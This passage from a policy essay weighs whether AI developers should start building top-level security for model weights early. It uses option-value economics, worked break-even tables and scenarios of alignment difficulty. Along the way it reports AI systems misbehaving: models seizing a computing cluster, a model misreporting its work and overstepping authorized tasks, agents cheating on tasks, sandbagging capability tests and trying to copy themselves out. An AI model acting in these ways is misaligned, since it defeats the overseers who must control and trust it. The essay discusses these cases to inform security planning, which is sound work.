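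AI also helps attackers. According to IFP, the OpenAI models behind the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face had also shared software exploits with each other and taken control of an OpenAI computing cluster. The cluster takeover matters most here because it happened at a frontier developer. A foreign state with models of similar ability could search a company's systems for flaws continuously.

Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI tools more slowly than attackers, since defenders have to evaluate a tool, get approvals and change critical systems without breaking them, while an attacker can try a new tool the same day. SL5 slows defenders further, because all code in a Weight Enclave has to pass testing and signing before it runs. But SL5 also makes the attackers' new skills less useful, because they can't reach an air-gapped network over the internet and have to go through its people, its suppliers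 or the data that staff carry in.

A developer also has to decide how far to trust security work done by AI. *AI Security Priorities* ranks research on generating secure code fifth in importance and warns that AI-written code can spread vulnerable software at scale. Thiergart and colleagues expect attackers to plant patterns in code that fool the models reviewing it. They also want SL5 to guard against AI systems that try to copy themselves out, and a model that designs the enclave would know the enclave's weak points. Until people can check such work independently, AI will probably save more time on writing the protections than on finding out whether they work.

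## The option-value argument for starting early

Even a crash programme would probably take about three years to reach SL5, so a developer may have to start before it knows whether it will need the protection. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. Their best-known result is that people should often wait before making an investment they can't undo.

### Why uncertainty usually favours waiting

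The classic example of an irreversible decision is whether to develop a tract of wild land, which Arrow and Fisher analyzed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The owner can preserve the land now and develop it later, but can't restore the wilderness after developing it. If the owner expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

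The benefit has an exact definition, which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out for two periods. Let θ stand for whatever the owner doesn't yet know. In the second period the land is worth B(0, θ) if it is still wild and B(1, θ) if someone has developed it. E means the average over all possible values of θ. Then:

Option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

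The first term is the owner's average payoff from learning θ and then picking the better use. The second is the average payoff from picking the use with the better average in advance. The difference is never negative, because choosing after learning θ can't do worse on average than choosing before. This holds even if the owner isn't risk-averse.

Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applied the same idea to business. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and earns $100 million in its first year. After that it earns either $150 million or $50 million a year forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a firm that builds now makes an average profit of $100 million. A firm that waits a year builds only if the factory will earn $150 million a year, so it makes $650 million half the time and loses nothing otherwise. In today's money, waiting is worth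 about $295 million on average, almost three times as much as building now. According to *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), it can be right to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

Fisher proves that the land model and the factory model are formally equivalent. In both, postponing has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

Much of the spending on SL5 would be irreversible in this sense. An OECD discussion of cost-benefit analysis gives the example of "dedicated" investment in equipment that has one specific use and can't readily be converted to another. A radio-shielded data hall comes close to that description. A developer that expects to learn how hard alignment is might conclude that it should wait to spend the money until it knows.

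But the OECD points out that lost benefits, like spending, can be irreversible. A developer can't get its weights back once a foreign state has stolen them, so waiting also risks a permanent loss.

The usual case for waiting also relies on what Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning", in which information arrives over time whether or not anyone invests. That is roughly true of alignment difficulty, since researchers will study it with or without a shielded hall. It is much less true of SL5, because a developer that never builds a pilot won't find out how long the work takes or whether a skilled attack team can get in.

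### When results take years

The factory in the example starts earning as soon as the firm pays for it. If it took several years to build, a firm that waited for good news would miss the profits available while it was building. In "Investment Lags" (1996), Bar-Ilan and Strange found that such lags can weaken or even reverse the usual tendency of uncertainty to delay investment. A firm that has already begun can profit if prices rise and limit its losses by abandoning the project if they fall, so more uncertainty increases its possible gains without a matching increase in its possible losses.

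Majd and Pindyck had reached the opposite conclusion in 1987. In their model, construction also takes time, but the firm spends gradually and can pause whenever the prospects worsen. Under these assumptions, uncertainty discourages investment more when construction takes time. SL5 resembles both models, because a developer can spend in stages and stop, as Majd and Pindyck assume, but if it waits too long it can't make up the years in which its weights were exposed.

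A closer parallel is an electricity company that must meet demand and can't raise its prices. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models such a company, which pays a penalty for every unit of demand it fails to meet and also pays to keep unused plant. A power shortage in the model corresponds to a developer's exposure period. In some cases the company does best to order new plant while it still has spare capacity, because demand will keep growing during construction.

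When construction took one year, greater uncertainty made the company wait longer and then build more. When it took eight years, greater uncertainty made the company build slightly earlier and smaller, for plausible costs. Bar-Ilan and colleagues also proved that if construction takes long enough and the company doesn't discount the future, its best plan is the same as if demand were certain to grow at its average rate. So a long construction time mostly removes the reason to wait, but it provides only a weak reason to hurry.

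Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, reported that an error affected all the numerical results in the 1996 paper and that some of its conclusions needed changing. Bar-Ilan and Strange already knew about the error and had suggested a correction. But the basic idea seems to survive. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, altered the model so that he could solve it without numerical simulation. In his version, uncertainty still discouraged investment when the delay was short, but when the delay was long, moderate uncertainty encouraged investment and high uncertainty discouraged it.

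Delaney's *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (2022) shows that the result also depends on how far investors trust their own odds. Knightian uncertainty means that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. Suppose a project costs 100 and its value grows by an average of 10 per cent a year. With Delaney's illustrative values, an investor should wait until the project is worth about 235 if it pays off immediately, but only until it is worth 157 if the payoff takes four years. If the investor distrusts the forecast enough to plan for a fall of 20 per cent a year, the four-year threshold rises to about 243.

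That reversal applies only partly to security. An investor who assumes the worst expects a poor return, but a developer who does so expects to need protection, which makes early work more valuable. Early work becomes less attractive only if the developer is pessimistic about whether SL5 would stop an attack.

### The argument in five premises

With long lead times, then, uncertainty alone is a poor reason to wait. The case for starting SL5 early needs more than that, and it rests on these premises:

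1. A developer may at some point need protection against top-priority state operations.
2. The protection takes L years from the decision to start.
3. Convincing evidence of the need arrives only W years before the need itself.
4. W is shorter than L.
5. The early steps cost little compared with the harm they can be expected to avoid.

If all five are true, a developer that waits for the evidence will be exposed for a time, and developers should start the long-lead items now. The conclusion also requires that early work brings the finish date forward. Spending more on a task with months to spare doesn't do that, and neither does designing a chip to requirements that later change.

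Dixit and Pindyck compare a chance to invest to a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price. A firm deciding whether to build a factory already has that option and gives it up by building. A developer with ordinary security doesn't yet have the option to switch on SL5 within six months, and can get it only by doing the slow work first. If it waits, it keeps its money but remains years away from protection.

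### Counting the exposed years

A simple model shows how much difference an early start makes. Suppose convincing evidence arrives S years from now, so the need itself arrives in year S + W. A developer that waits starts work in year S and finishes in year S + L. Its exposure period is:

Exposure if it waits = max(0, L − W)

A developer that starts now works on the long-lead items and holds back from activation until the evidence arrives. Activation takes a years and is part of the lead time L. Full protection is therefore in place in year L or year S + a, whichever is later:

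Exposure if it starts now = max(0, max(L, S + a) − S − W)

Suppose the security work has a lead time of four years, evidence of the need appears in year 2, the need itself arrives a year later, and activation takes six months. A developer that waits for the evidence finishes in year 6 and is exposed for three years, while one that starts now finishes in year 4 and is exposed for one.

Suppose the early work costs $3 billion and each exposed year does $20 billion of harm. If the developer turns out to need the protection, starting early avoids two exposed years, or $40 billion of harm. Starting early is therefore worthwhile if the chance of needing the protection is above 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. This threshold is slightly too high, because a developer that waits and then needs SL5 will have to spend the $3 billion anyway. Counting the early cost as wasted only when the need never arises lowers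 the threshold to about 7 per cent.

The table changes one number at a time and keeps the simpler method.

| Case | Exposed years if it waits | Exposed years if it starts now | Starting now pays if the chance of need is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 3 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Lead time of 3 years | 2 | 0 | 7.5% |
| Lead time of 5 years | 4 | 2 | 7.5% |
| Evidence in 6 months | 3 | 2.5 | 30% |
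| Evidence in 6 years | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| Warning time of 3 years | 1 | 0 | 15% |
| Warning time of 5 years | 0 | 0 | Never |

The dispute over whether SL5 takes three years or five does not affect the decision here. A longer lead time adds exposed years whether or not the developer starts early, and starting early still gains only the two years before the evidence would have arrived. When the evidence arrives and when the need arises matter more. If the evidence is only six months away, the developer gains little by starting before it arrives.

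With five years of warning, waiting is better. The evidence arrives in year 2, the developer finishes in year 6, and the need arises in year 7. A developer that started at once would be no safer and might have spent $3 billion on protection it never used. The argument for starting early therefore depends heavily on the warning time being short, which is a claim about AI research that can't be settled with an investment model. A developer that considers one year and five years of warning equally likely would avoid one exposed year on average by starting at once, so its threshold would be 15 per cent.

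The model probably makes waiting look better than it is by assuming the same four-year lead time for late starters as for early ones. Evidence that convinces one developer is likely to convince its rivals and several governments too. They would then all compete for the same chip designers, specialist builders and vetting staff. *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible* argues similarly that a postponed environmental project may later have to compete with newer ones for the capacity to carry it out. If the rush added 18 months for late starters, waiting would mean four and a half years of exposure instead of three, and the threshold would fall to about 4 per cent.

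### Building the option without using it

Advocates of early work on SL5 are mostly asking developers to build an option they may never use. Nevo calls this "creating optionality" and argues that it does not in itself slow AI progress, since the heavy restrictions begin only when someone uses the protections. He is mostly right, because researchers can keep working normally while engineers develop a chip or test a pilot site. But some of those engineers might otherwise have been building AI systems.

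The SL5 Task Force uses the word in much the same way. The first version of its draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, therefore covers only requirements with long lead times and leaves many other necessary controls for later. The example uses their six-month activation target as the value of a.

Even if Thiergart was right in 2025 that the field was about three years late, starting now is still better than waiting. In the basic example, each further year of delay before the evidence arrives adds a year of exposure.

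Developing the protection early is useful only if somebody activates it in time. Nevo leaves open whether a government would require companies to adopt the tools, pay them to do so or leave the decision to them, and whether agencies might take over a company's system and protect it themselves. If a company in a close race has only an even chance of activating the protection when the evidence arrives, the early work avoids half as much harm on average and the threshold doubles to 15 per cent.

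Spending in stages limits how much a developer loses if the protection turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the $3 billion is split into $200 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $2 billion over the last two. If strong evidence after two years shows that the protection isn't needed, the developer can stop after losing $1 billion. If the evidence shows a need, the developer has a two-year head start and has spent only money it would have had to spend anyway. With this schedule, starting now is worthwhile if the chance of need is above about 2.4 per cent.

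This calculation assumes that the developer will get clear evidence if there is no need. It may instead get no evidence either way, and not know whether the danger is absent or only delayed. A manager who has already spent $1 billion may also find reasons to spend the next $2 billion. The developer can reduce both problems by deciding in advance what would make it pause, continue or accelerate, and by naming someone other than the project's manager to choose among them.

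Settling the requirements is the cheapest stage and can be easy to justify. The worked schedule above allows six months for it. If the work costs $50 million and brings full protection forward by six months, it avoids $10 billion of harm whenever the need arises. It therefore breaks even at a 0.5 per cent chance of need.

The full-scale sites in Nevo's plan, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, are much harder to justify. If the early cost is $20 billion and everything else is as in the basic example, the chance of need must be above 50 per cent to justify starting early. A government could reasonably pay for the design and the pilots now even if it thought the chance of need was far too low to justify the full-scale site.

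### Doubts about the numbers

The figure of $20 billion a year is invented, and the rest of the calculation depends on it. A developer can use the model without trusting that figure by working out how much harm an exposed year would have to do to justify starting now. In the basic example, the harm would have to exceed $3 billion if the developer puts the chance of need at 50 per cent, $15 billion at 10 per cent, and $150 billion at 1 per cent.

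Training costs alone can't justify figures like these. The highest training cost RAND cited in 2024 was about $200 million, and the developer still has its own copy after a theft. Nearly all the harm would have to come from what a hostile state did with the model, or from the loss of a commercial or military lead. If a stolen model would merely save a rival some computing time, the fifth premise is false.

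Nevo points out that companies would bear only a fraction of the harm. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in a war, the company's peacetime profits would be unaffected. If a company expects to bear a tenth of the $20 billion, its threshold rises from 7.5 to 75 per cent. Waiting could then make financial sense for it, even though its country would be better off if the company started early.

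Another weakness is that the model assigns the same harm to every exposed year. A state that steals the weights in the first year has already done much of the damage. Suppose attackers who try have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in each exposed year, and that a single theft does $40 billion of harm. The first exposed year still does $20 billion of harm on average. But cutting the exposure from three years to one lowers the chance of theft from 87.5 to 50 per cent, which avoids only $15 billion of harm on average and raises the threshold to 20 per cent.

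If attackers have a 90 per cent chance of stealing the weights each year, and a theft does $22 billion of harm, starting early avoids only about $2 billion of expected harm. It would cost more than it saves even if the need were certain. Against such a capable attacker, protection is worth far more if it arrives before the need than if it arrives a year late. This objection is weaker when developers replace their models quickly, because a state that stole last year's model would have to break in again to keep up.

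Very large harms cause a different problem because they make the threshold very low. If an exposed year could cost $10 trillion, the threshold in the basic example falls to 0.015 per cent. Nobody can tell a real probability that small from a guess, and the same reasoning would justify spending $3 billion on many other precautions, some of which would conflict with each other. Some versions of the precautionary principle avoid probabilities by holding that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse failing to prevent serious damage. But the principle gives a developer little help in deciding how much to spend, and OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reports that it has no universally accepted definition.

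The case for early work on SL5 is stronger if it doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. A threshold of 7.5 per cent is about one chance in thirteen, which is large enough to debate using evidence about AI progress and state espionage. Those who accept the premises should explain why they think the chance is at least that high, and compare SL5 with other uses of the money, including cheaper protections against weaker attackers.

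The option can also lose value over time. A shielded hall lasts for decades, but chips become too slow for new models, background checks go out of date and trained staff leave. Suppose the evidence doesn't arrive for 12 years. The long-lead items are ready after three and a half years, so the developer has to maintain them for another eight and a half. At $500 million a year, the upkeep comes to $4.25 billion, more than the original work cost. The early start still avoids all three exposed years, but the threshold rises from 5 to about 12 per cent.

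If the developer skips the upkeep, activation might take three years instead of six months. The developer would then be exposed for two years, only one year less than if it had never started, and the threshold would be 15 per cent. Its managers might also still believe they were six months from full protection, and so let the company build more dangerous models. They could check this by moving a real model into the secure site once a year and timing how long it takes.

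## Why evidence about alignment difficulty may come too late

In the basic example above, early work is worth doing at a 7.5 per cent chance of need if the warning time is one year, and never worth doing if it is five years. A developer's warning time depends on what it is waiting to learn. It might want proof that a stolen model would be dangerous, that foreign states are trying to steal one, or that alignment is hard, and evidence on these questions arrives at very different times.

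### What the case for security needs

Public evidence already shows that states can put frontier models to hostile use. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool Claude Code to try to break into about thirty targets around the world, with some success. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes further operations over six months, some by suspected state-sponsored groups. Anthropic could disrupt these operations because the attackers were using its service.

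Models whose weights anyone can download show what attackers do without that supervision. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries.

The evidence that states are trying to steal weights is much thinner. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China's embassy rejected the charge, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. But the alleged method was distillation,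 which needs only a model's answers, so securing the weights would not have stopped it.

Distillation arguably makes theft less likely for models on public sale, since a state that can get much of a model's ability through its answers has less reason to mount a billion-dollar operation to steal it. This doesn't apply to models that a company keeps for its own research, because outsiders can't query them. The SL5 draft is mainly about these internal models.

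The other signs concern motive. Google's threat analysts list model weights among "high-value targets for espionage", according to CNN. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, has named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen therefore knows which models matter, though this doesn't show that his ministry has tried to copy them.

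Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, has asked five American companies for data on all known attempts to access their weights. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French translation of a Reuters story by Alper, reports that few thefts are publicly known. The companies' answers would be valuable, but the companies can report only the attempts they noticed. A developer that waits for proof of a state operation may get it only after the weights have been stolen.

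The case for SL5 depends on good evidence that stolen models are dangerous and a reasonable expectation that states will try to steal them, not on alignment being hard. A model that reliably does what its operator wants could be very useful to a thief, who becomes its operator. Thiergart and colleagues base their threat model on states' incentives. They treat misaligned models as a kind of insider but leave measures specific to them to later versions, and they expect defences against misaligned models to overlap substantially with defences against states.

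Proof that alignment is hard would therefore strengthen the case for starting to secure model weights early, but a developer that waits for it before starting is waiting for the wrong evidence, which may also be the last to arrive.

### Three scenarios that can look alike

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios:

- **Optimistic:** existing methods are already largely sufficient for alignment, and there is very little chance of a catastrophe from safety failures. Anthropic's examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles.
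- **Intermediate:** a catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large and focused scientific effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic also describes a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might have to halt AI progress while researchers work on the problem.

Pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, which is a problem for anyone planning to wait. Some failures could appear only once a model understands its own situation well enough to deceive people, or develops strategies people can't follow. Anthropic compares this to a chess novice who can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. It says signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", and concludes that developers should assume they may be in one until they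 have sufficient evidence that they aren't.

Passing safety tests may be only weak evidence against a pessimistic scenario. Suppose a developer puts the chance of such a scenario at 20 per cent, and its newest model passes every test. If a model would certainly pass in the other scenarios and would pass 90 per cent of the time in the pessimistic one, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. If a model would pass only 30 per cent of the time in the pessimistic scenario, the chance would fall to about 7 per cent. Waiting for evidence makes more sense if researchers can soon build tests that models are this unlikely to pass in the pessimistic scenario.

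Anthropic also says that many of its most serious concerns might arise only in systems close to human ability, and that showing a large model to be dangerous will probably require first having such a model. If so, the decisive evidence will come from the model a state would most want to steal, and its weights will already be on the company's servers when researchers get the result.

This is one company's view, and it is hard to test because it discounts evidence that alignment is easy before that evidence arrives. Someone who applied it too strictly could never accept that conclusion. Failures may also appear first in milder forms in weaker models, which would give developers years of useful warning. Experience in 2026 gives some support to both the company's view and this objection.

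### Two results from 2026

The more hopeful result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, were asked to correct ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and cheating on tasks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and shared results with the others. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which human specialists had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, although the humans could not test and improve their ideas.

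In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version then scored 65 per cent on simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model had therefore done much of the alignment of a stronger one.

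Chen and colleagues caution that their agents could only fix failures that someone had already learned to measure. Nobody has built tests for new or very rare failures, so the agents would have nothing to work on. The study didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only when a model works alone for days. Experiments on these would be slow, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, though never in a method the study reported. This evidence fits an optimistic or intermediate scenario, but also a pessimistic one in which the failures that matter haven't appeared yet.

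A month later, on 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles without overstepping its limits.

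That could mean alignment gets harder as models become more persistent. But OpenAI found the problem before release and plans to look for the cause while it continues refining the model. If the next version is capable and well behaved, the episode will look like an ordinary engineering setback. Even a complete fix wouldn't show that the same methods will work on much stronger systems.

The order of events matters more for security than the diagnosis, because OpenAI learned about the problem after it had trained the model. Withholding the model from customers did not protect its weights, and a state that had copied them would have had a capable agent with a known tendency to exceed its instructions.

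Passed tests also deserve less trust than before. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce the reassuring results Anthropic warned about in 2023.

### How an if-then commitment can fire too late

Many developers try to handle this uncertainty with if-then commitments, promises to add a protection once a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic announced in 2023 that it planned to develop models beyond a certain threshold only if it could meet safety standards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. The SL5 draft allows the same approach because each organisation sets the capability thresholds above which its models need SL5.

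With if-then commitments, people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what to do if a model passes a particular test, and nobody pays for protection against a danger that never arises. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Such commitments handle this dilemma well when the protection is quick to add. If engineers can build a new filter for a model's answers in six weeks, they can reasonably wait for the test result before starting.

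SL5 takes far longer than six weeks to build: 54 months in the worked schedule. Suppose a company promises to start building it when a model passes a certain test, and this happens, on average, 12 months before models become worth a top-priority effort to steal. When the need arises, the company will still be 42 months from full protection. It can stop developing its best models for those three and a half years or carry on without the protection. If its rivals carry on, its managers will be under great pressure to rewrite the promise.

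Even 12 months is optimistic. If the company runs the test every six months and its managers take another two to accept the result, up to eight of the 12 months pass before anyone starts work. If the model deliberately does badly on the test, the delay could take up the remaining four.

### Earlier triggers and promises about preparation

One repair is to set the trigger earlier, so that the expected time from trigger to need is at least as long as the lead time. Suppose SL5 becomes necessary when models can do a month of skilled work unaided, or about 170 hours, and the length of task they can handle doubles every six months. Over a lead time of 54 months, that length would double nine times, a factor of 512, so the trigger would have to be a task of about 20 minutes. But Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could already reliably complete some programming tasks of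 about half an hour. On these assumptions, the trigger has already been met, and the repaired commitment means starting now.

If the need arises only when models can do six months of work, or about 1,000 hours, the trigger becomes a task of about two hours and is reached some 15 months later. An early trigger therefore depends on a forecast of how quickly models will improve and a guess about which ability makes them worth stealing. If progress is twice as fast as expected, models reach that ability 27 months after the trigger instead of 54, and the protection is 27 months late.

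The other fix is to tie the promise to how far the preparations have progressed. A company could promise to have the long-lead items ready by a fixed date and use the capability test only to decide when to activate them. Or it could promise not to train a model above a certain size until an outside team has confirmed that the company could switch to SL5 within six months. The table compares these promises, assuming the capability test gives 12 months of warning.

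| Promise | When the slow work starts | Full protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build SL5 when a model passes the test | 12 months before the need | 42 months late |
| Build SL5 at a much earlier trigger | 54 months before the need, if the forecast is right | On time |
| Finish the long-lead items by a fixed date, activate when a model passes the test | At once | 6 months early, if the items are ready when the model passes |

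Outsiders can check a promise about preparation more easily than one about capability. They can see whether a chip contract contains the required clauses or whether a shielded hall exists, without having to determine what a model can do. The weakness of a promise to prepare is that the company spends money even if the need never arises. The company might also build the wrong thing to meet a deadline, which is the first half of the evidence dilemma. Spending in stages would limit both losses.

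### When the need might arise

The SL5 draft's main use case, a laboratory close to automating its research, may exist soon. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, and the draft quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI may be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation. Counting from the draft's publication in March 2026, that means 2027 or early 2028. The table shows how late SL5 would be if the need arose in March 2028.

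| Plan | Full protection | Months after March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force target, start of its 2028/2029 window plus six months to activate | July 2028 | About 4 |
| Crash programme of three years from October 2026 | October 2029 | 19 |
| Task Force target, end of its window plus six months to activate | Mid-2030 | About 27 |
| Worked schedule from October 2026 | April 2031 | 37 |

No plan would reach SL5 by March 2028. If the fast forecasts are right, SL5 can only shorten the period of exposure, and the money may do more good if spent on measures that take months, such as cutting the number of people and machines with access to the weights. But March 2028 is a company's target and could slip. A system that OpenAI calls an automated researcher might also still need a lot of human help, which would make it less tempting to steal. However, Chen Yixin's interest in models with strong hacking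 abilities suggests that the need could come before research is automated.

There are also good reasons to expect slower progress. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off by 2030, for instance because developers run short of data or energy, and just as plausible that it will continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They note that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer tasks, a serious handicap for research that takes months. Experiments also take time, however clever the researcher is. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that very large effects from AI could begin "perhaps in the coming decade", which could mean as late as 2033. It also admitted that almost everyone who has made such a claim about their own work has been wrong.

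Waiting is the better plan for someone confident in the slow forecast. If the need doesn't arise until January 2035, a developer on the 54-month schedule could begin in July 2030 and still finish on time. One that started in October 2026 would have its long-lead items ready in October 2030 and would maintain them for almost four years before activation. That would cost about $1.9 billion at the $500 million a year assumed earlier, and many of the chips would be out of date by then. The developer that waited could buy better chips, follow a more mature standard and learn from other people's pilot sites.

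Slow progress can also lengthen the warning time. If automation spreads through AI research one task at a time over ten years, developers and governments will have many chances to notice how valuable the models are becoming. But progress could also be slow until 2033 and then speed up sharply once AI systems start improving their successors, which would leave no more warning than the same speed-up in 2028.

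A developer unsure which forecast to believe has to weigh them. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that the need begins in April 2029, 10 per cent that it begins in April 2032, and 80 per cent that it begins in 2035 or later, or never. Starting in October 2029 instead of October 2026 would add three exposed years in the first case, two in the second and none in the third, or half a year on average. At the invented figure of $20 billion of harm a year, the delay adds $10 billion of expected harm, well above the $3 billion assumed for the early work. At $5 billion a year it adds $2.5 billion, and waiting is slightly better. So a developer that thinks the slow forecasts are probably right can still have reason to start now, if it expects each exposed year to do enough harm.

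## What early security is worth if alignment proves easy or hard

A developer that can't predict how hard alignment will be might hope that protecting the weights is worthwhile regardless. A good way to test this is to consider Anthropic's optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios in turn, as the easy, intermediate and hard cases.

### What a theft would do in each case

If alignment is easy, a thief can get a stolen model to follow their instructions, and the original safeguards do little to prevent it. Jeffrey Ladish said his research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a Meta model with public weights, for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 wasn't capable enough for this to be very dangerous, but a hostile state that did the same to a much stronger model would have a reliable assistant for hacking or weapons research, with little risk of losing control of it.

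SL5 would make that less likely, or at least delay it. It wouldn't stop the state from training its own model or affect what the developer or the developer's government does with the original. The value of security in this case depends on how much better the stolen model is than what the state already has.

If alignment is moderately difficult, a model is safe only while the people running it do a lot of careful work. Ladish says that most plans for alignment, or for AI control (getting useful work out of a model that may not be aligned), need a cautious developer. Thieves get the model without the team that knows its faults, and they may not want to spend months rebuilding the safeguards. Ladish also thinks a government that resorts to stealing a model is probably under pressure and more likely than most to skip precautions. A theft also shortens the developer's lead, which leaves the developer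 less time to spend on safety.

SL5 helps here by limiting how many organisations have to be careful. But it doesn't make the developer careful, and a developer that rushes can cause the catastrophe even if its weights are secure.

If alignment proves hard, the value of early security depends heavily on whether the developer stops running the model. If each organisation running it had a 10 per cent chance each year of losing control, the chance of somebody losing control within three years would be 27 per cent with only the developer running it and 47 per cent with a thief running a copy as well. If the annual chance were 90 per cent, the developer alone would have a 99.9 per cent chance of losing control within three years, so a thief's copy would add almost nothing to the risk.

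Security is worth far more if the developer sees the danger and shuts the model down, because a stolen copy could then cause a catastrophe that would otherwise not happen. Security still can't make a rival give up a model that the rival trained.

SL5 may also help contain the model itself, because Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences needed for that to overlap with those against spies. A barrier that stops a spy from sending out the weights should also stop the model from doing so. Some of the spending would therefore be useful even if no state ever tried to steal the model. But alignment is hard precisely when a model can outwit its guards. Even a contained model could do harm through the work people ask it to do, for example by planting flaws in code they then use outside.

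### Why security is not a dominant choice

In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Someone with a dominant option can choose it without estimating probabilities. The table applies this test to early security, using the $3 billion cost from the earlier examples and invented figures for the harm avoided.

| Case | Harm avoided | Result after paying $3 billion |
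|---|---|---|
| Easy, and a state would steal the model | $10 billion | Gain of $7 billion |
| Easy, and no state tries | Nothing | Loss of $3 billion |
| Intermediate, and a state would steal the model | $30 billion | Gain of $27 billion |
| Hard, a state would steal the model, and the developer shuts it down | $40 billion | Gain of $37 billion |
| Hard, a state would steal the model, and the developer keeps running it | $1 billion | Loss of $2 billion |

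If security were free, it would dominate doing nothing, because no figure in the middle column is negative and most are positive. Once the developer has to pay for it, security loses money in two of the five cases, and a single losing case is enough to rule out dominance. Security still wouldn't dominate at a lower cost, because any spending is a loss when nobody tries to steal the model.

Dominance arguments also assume that the choice doesn't affect which case occurs. That is true of alignment difficulty, because better security doesn't make a model easier to align, but it is less true of how other people behave. Strong security may deter some attackers, but the forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that it could also encourage countries to race. Countries have less reason to hurry if the loser can steal the winner's model, because winning is then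 worth less. The post doesn't claim that this effect is likely or that security does more harm than good. Security could also reduce the pressure to hurry, because a developer that expects its model to be stolen has a reason to use it quickly.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that security is useful in the many cases where a state wants the model and would do more harm with it than its owner would. A developer still has to judge how likely those cases are, so it still needs the break-even calculation.

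### Know-how leaks even if the weights don't

A state that can't steal a model may be able to learn how to build one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning new methods that materially improve AI systems. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, so a country short of chips could make up for some of the shortage by stealing methods.

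Know-how is also very hard to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated human spying as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which modern language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The best reply is that weights provide "immediate, deployable capability", as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it, while know-how is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Their example of such know-how is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A spy who stole that method before its publication would not have gained a new model, but his country could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Protecting the weights therefore helps most against states that lack computing power or want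 to use a model immediately.

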